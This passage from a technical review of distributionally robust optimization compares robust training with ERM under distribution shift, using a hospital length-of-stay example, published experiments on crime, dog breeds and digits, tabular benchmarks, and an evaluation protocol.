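Adding the two lines gives (t₂ − t₁)(s₂ − s₁) ≤ 0, so s₂ is at most s₁. The first line then implies that m₂ is at least m₁. A larger radius therefore gives an equal or smaller spread of losses and an equal or higher average loss.

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, extend this idea to other small uncertainty sets. They write the worst-case risk as the source risk plus a multiple of the "worst-case sensitivity", the rate at which the worst-case risk rises as the set starts to grow. This sensitivity is the standard deviation of the loss for smooth divergences such as KL and chi-square, and the gap between the largest and smallest loss for total variation. Varying the radius traces a nearly efficient frontier between average loss and sensitivity, and Gotoh and colleagues suggest plotting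 this frontier to choose the radius.

On a finite sample, ERM minimises only the average training loss, so its true source risk can be above the minimum. A robust model may have lower risk than the ERM model even on new source data if robust training reduces overfitting.

### Tracing the curve with two groups

Suppose a hospital predicts the same length of stay, θ days, for every patient. Patients under 75 make up 90% of the source and stay two days on average, while older patients stay six. The variance within each group is 1, and the loss is squared error. The adversary may change only the share of older patients.

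A chi-square adversary can raise that share from 0.1 to q = 0.1 + 0.3√(2ρ). The best prediction against it is the mean stay at that share, 2 + 4q. The source risk is then

2.44 + 16(q − 0.1)² = 2.44 + 2.88ρ.

Once q reaches ½, the two groups have equal losses and a larger radius no longer changes the prediction.

| Radius ρ | Prediction (days) | Source risk (10% older) | Risk with 30% older | Risk for older patients |
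|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 2.40 | 2.44 | 5.00 | 13.96 |
| 0.02 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 4.67 | 12.29 |
| 0.125 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 4.40 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.60 | 3.88 | 4.52 | 6.76 |
| 0.89 or more | 4.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Going from ERM to ρ = 0.02 raises the source risk by only 0.06, because the source risk is flat at its minimum, and lowers the risk on a target with 30% older patients by 0.33. Going from ρ = 0.5 to 0.89 raises the source risk by another 1.12 and also raises the risk on that target.

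A robust model beats ERM here only if the target's share of older patients exceeds the midpoint between 10% and q. At ρ = 0.5 that midpoint is 25%, and the uncertainty set contains every share from 0 to 40%. ERM is therefore better for shares below 25%, which make up more than half of that range and include some populations older than the source.

The choice of divergence makes no difference in this example once the radius is tuned. A chi-square radius of 0.5, a KL radius of 0.31, a total variation radius of 0.3 and CVaR with α = 0.25 all let the share rise to 40% and give a prediction of 3.6 days. With more groups, the adversaries for different divergences distribute their weight differently, so the models can differ.

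### When the real shift goes another way

Li and colleagues tested how much the direction of the shift matters, using Wasserstein sets. In their simulation, a shop stocks two products before it knows the demand, and running out of the second costs more. They set the radius to the true size of the shift and drew 500 random directions. The robust order had a lower loss than ERM overall, but not in every direction. The robust order adds stock of the second product, which helps little when demand rises mainly for the first.

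They then fixed the direction of the shift and varied its assumed size from one-third to four times the true value. When demand rose mainly for the first product, robust ordering performed increasingly worse than ERM as the overestimate grew.

In a larger simulation with ten stores, overestimating the shift also made the robust plan much more expensive than ERM's when advance stock cost 5 a unit and emergency orders cost 30. The disadvantage shrank as advance stock became more expensive, because the robust plan then ordered more cautiously.

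### Duchi and Namkoong's experiments

Duchi and Namkoong compared ERM with robust training on simulated data and three real datasets, using joint uncertainty sets in every experiment. Their rotated-label simulation, described earlier, turns the labelling rule by up to 180 degrees and has no covariate shift.

The robust models' lower loss under large rotations may also come from smaller scores rather than a better boundary. The simulation uses the hinge loss, which penalises errors more when the scores are larger in magnitude. A model that gives every example a score of zero has a loss of 1 at any rotation. After a half turn, a model that keeps the original boundary always has a higher loss.

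Another simulation has two hidden groups, a majority and a 10% minority. The outcome is a noisy linear function of two inputs, and the second coefficient is 1 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. These values come from the journal version, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via DRO*, because the preprint lists the same coefficients for both groups. With unlimited data, ERM would give a second coefficient of 0.91, with an average loss of 0.04 and a minority loss of 0.33. A coefficient of 0.55 equalises the two groups' losses at 0.11.

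The paper's benchmark is a maximin estimator, which uses the group labels to maximise the explained variance in whichever group has less of it. With unlimited data, its coefficient would be 0.1, the same as the minority's. Its loss would be almost zero on the minority but 0.37 on average. Robust models trained on 1,000 examples without group labels fell between ERM and this benchmark.

#### Crime rates and dog breeds

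In the crime experiment, Duchi and Namkoong predicted violent crime per head from 122 attributes of a community. They randomly split 2,118 communities into 1,800 for training and 318 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. They fitted linear models under absolute loss, using chi-square uncertainty sets with radii from 0.001 to 10. For comparison, they also fitted linear models by ERM with three standard penalties on the coefficients, each at five strengths.

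The robust models had similar or slightly higher median losses and much smaller maximum losses. As the radius grew, the median rose slowly and the maximum fell. Random splits contain no distribution shift, so the experiment supports robust training for reducing tail losses within the same population. The maximum is also noisy because it depends on one community out of 318.

In the dog experiment, a classifier names the breed in a photograph. The training set has 100 images for each of 120 breeds, and a prediction counts as correct if the true breed is among the classifier's five highest-scoring breeds.

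| Accuracy | ERM | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest breed for each model | 3% | 17% |
| All breeds | 28% | 38% |

Robust training helped the hardest breed most, but it also raised overall accuracy by ten points, so it did not sacrifice average performance for the tail. Duchi and Namkoong suspect a regularisation effect, but class imbalance could also be a reason. They trained a separate classifier for each breed, with 100 positive images and 11,900 negative ones, and the adversary can correct that imbalance by upweighting the positives. Simple class weights would be a useful extra baseline. Accuracy on the breeds where ERM performed worst improved up to ρ = 10 and then declined.

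#### Handwritten digits with a typewritten minority

The digit experiment comes closest to covariate shift, since an image normally determines its label. Between 0 and 10% of the 60,000 training images are typewritten, and the rest are handwritten. The images are not marked by type for the learner, which fits a linear classifier to features from a small neural network. The robust version uses a chi-square radius of 50. The table gives errors on typewritten test digits.

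| Typewritten training images | Share | ERM error (%) | Robust error (%) | ERM error on digit 6 (%) | Robust error on digit 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17.35 | 16.78 | 35.63 | 38.39 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.06 | 14.27 |
| 100 | 0.17% | 11.05 | 9.48 | 19.69 | 12.80 |
| 600 | 1% | 6.01 | 5.18 | 7.97 | 7.97 |
| 1,000 | 1.67% | 5.07 | 3.82 | 6.59 | 5.91 |
| 6,000 | 10% | 2.10 | 0.61 | 1.77 | 0.39 |

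When typewritten images made up 10% of the training set, robust training removed 71% of the errors on typewritten images. When the training set had none, it removed only 3%, and the error on digit 6 rose. The adversary then had no typewritten images to upweight, so the guarantee does not cover the small overall improvement.

The error on handwritten digits rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points but stayed below 1%. When typewritten digits made up 10% of the source data, the lower error on them roughly offset the higher error on handwritten digits, so the source error changed by between −0.06 and +0.03 points. When typewritten digits made up 1%, the source error rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 points.

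A radius of 50 is just enough to include an all-typewritten target when the minority share is 1%. With 60 typewritten images, the required radius is about 500, yet robust training still lowered the error by 1.7 points. Whether the uncertainty set contains the target therefore doesn't predict the size of the gain well. Duchi and Namkoong note that the effects are not always strong, and suspect this is because the test data differ from the worst case.

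When the training set had few or no typewritten images, adding some helped far more than robust training. Adding 60 to a set that had none cut ERM's error by 5.2 points, nine times the improvement from robust training on the original set. With 600 typewritten images, robust training helped about as much as adding 400 more, since its error of 5.18% nearly matched ERM's 5.07% with 1,000.

### Benchmarks on natural shifts

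Early benchmarks such as WILDS (2021) collected datasets with natural shifts, for example between hospitals or regions. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reported that models with higher source accuracy usually had higher target accuracy too, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 tasks and 19 types of model. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), by Liu, Wang and colleagues, compared 22 methods on seven shifts and suggested collecting target data from the input regions where the relation between inputs and label had changed.

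*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is a later and much larger test by the same team, covering 172 source–target pairs from eight tabular datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. Model class and hyperparameters affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

Changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common shift in this benchmark. Input-only sets exclude such changes, and a joint set helps only if the real change resembles the one the adversary makes. The result is therefore strong evidence against assuming covariate shift in tabular data without checking, but weaker evidence about how robust training performs when covariate shift holds.

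A method built around the expected shift had better results in a study of a US online retailer, *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The study predicted which new customers would not buy again within a year. The training customers had joined before the retailer's first "buy one, get two free" promotion, and the test customers joined in six later months. The promotion changed the mix of customers and reversed the association between large emailed discounts and leaving.

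The score was the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen lost customer above a randomly chosen retained one. Averaged over the six months, it was 0.659 for ERM, 0.670 for group DRO and 0.689 for the new method, which scored highest in every month. The new method perturbs each customer's features while keeping the label, and steers the perturbations towards regions where models from different periods disagree. It does not use a divergence ball. Duan and colleagues tuned the method by leaving out one training domain at a time.

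In their second task, they predicted deaths in intensive care, training on three US regions and testing on the fourth. The improvements over ERM were larger than in the first task, which they attribute to the shift being mainly in the inputs. This fits the theory, but the shop and hospital tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these two alone whether the type of shift explains the larger improvements.

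Large pretrained models still have this problem. TabPFN is a pretrained network that predicts a table's missing labels by attending to labelled rows. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated data with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the labelled rows. On a test set with groups of equal size, TabPFN's mean accuracy was about 66%, but its accuracy on the worst group was about 31%.

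Their remedy estimates groups by clustering the network's internal representations within each class, then applies group DRO. It trains 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model), which control how strongly each new case attends to each labelled row. For minority cases, the median share of attention on rows from their own group rose from 0.23 to 0.56. Across five real benchmarks, the method had higher average worst-group accuracy than the original model and the robust baselines that used no group labels, and its mean accuracy remained competitive. Because the method clusters within classes, the adversary can also change the label frequencies, so the gains do not come only from protection against covariate shift.

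### Does the divergence or the tuning matter more?

For the accuracy of the trained model, the evidence favours tuning. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues supports this, as do the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which group DRO's gain on the celebrity photographs depended on strong regularisation. Theory also supports it when the radius is small, because all smooth divergences then penalise the same standard deviation.

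The choice of divergence matters more when the radius is large and the data contain rare groups, heavy-tailed losses or wrong labels. It also determines how tight the bound on the target risk is. A sensible order is to choose the model class and regularisation first, then rule out divergences that the loss or the labels make unsafe, then tune the radius, and finally compare the remaining divergences.

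### When robust training is worth it

A break-even calculation helps when the main risk is that one group grows. If robust training raises the majority's error by c and lowers the minority's by g, it lowers the target error when the minority's share of the target exceeds

c/(c + g).

For the digits, with 10% typewritten training images, c is 0.1 to 0.2 points and g is 1.49, so the break-even share is between 6% and 12%. With 1% typewritten images, it is between 11% and 19%. Robust training is attractive if the minority could plausibly grow well beyond the break-even share, or if errors on it are especially harmful.

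When the target's inputs are known, reweighting is usually better than robust training. In the length-of-stay example, reweighting for a target with 30% older patients gives a prediction of 3.2 days and a risk of 4.36, the lowest possible for that target. Robust training with a chi-square radius of 0.22 gives the same prediction, but choosing that radius requires knowing the share of older patients.

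Collecting new labels is a better choice than robust training when the source barely covers the target or when the relation between inputs and labels has changed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* offers a way to check for both by splitting a drop in performance into three parts. These come from changes in that relation, from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and from a greater frequency of hard but familiar inputs. Worst-case training over a reweighted source is designed for the third.

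### An evaluation protocol

A fair test needs labelled data from several shifts, such as different hospitals, regions or years.

1. **Separate the shifts before training.** Use some hospitals for training, others for tuning and the rest for a single final test. If there are few, leave out each one in turn for testing and repeat all the tuning without it. Choosing the radius on the test hospital gives the learner information that it would not have in use.

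2. **Fix the selection rule in advance.** For example, choose the model with the lowest loss on the worst tuning hospital among those whose source loss is at most 2% above ERM's. The limit states how much source performance the user is willing to give up.

3. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** ERM should have the same architectures, penalties, stopping times and number of trials as the robust method. Suppose 50 settings are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 50 then looks about 2.2 points better than a single run.

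4. **Include the practical alternatives.** These are reweighting when unlabelled target inputs exist, class or group weights when those labels exist, and ERM with as many extra labelled examples as the project could afford.

5. **Report several losses.** The minimum is the source loss, the average loss on each test shift, the loss of the worst group and the loss in the tail. Tail loss needs a graded score such as log loss, because the worst 5% of zero-or-one errors average 1 for any classifier with an error rate above 5%. For covariate shift, the tail should consist of inputs with a high estimated conditional risk.

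6. **Correct for noise in the worst group.** If a model is 80% accurate on each of ten groups, and each has 100 test cases, the lowest observed accuracy will average about 74%. Identifying the worst group on one half of the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half removes this bias.

7. **Count shifts as well as examples.** Thousands of patients from one new hospital still show only one shift. If two methods were equally good, the robust one would win at all six of six independent hospitals about 1.6% of the time. Six consecutive months at one company are weaker evidence, because the same event may have caused the shift in all of them.

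8. **Show the whole curve.** Plot source loss against loss on the held-out shifts for every radius tried, with ERM at zero. A gain that appears at only one radius is probably noise or lucky tuning, whereas a broad range of good radii means that the user can set the radius roughly and still benefit.
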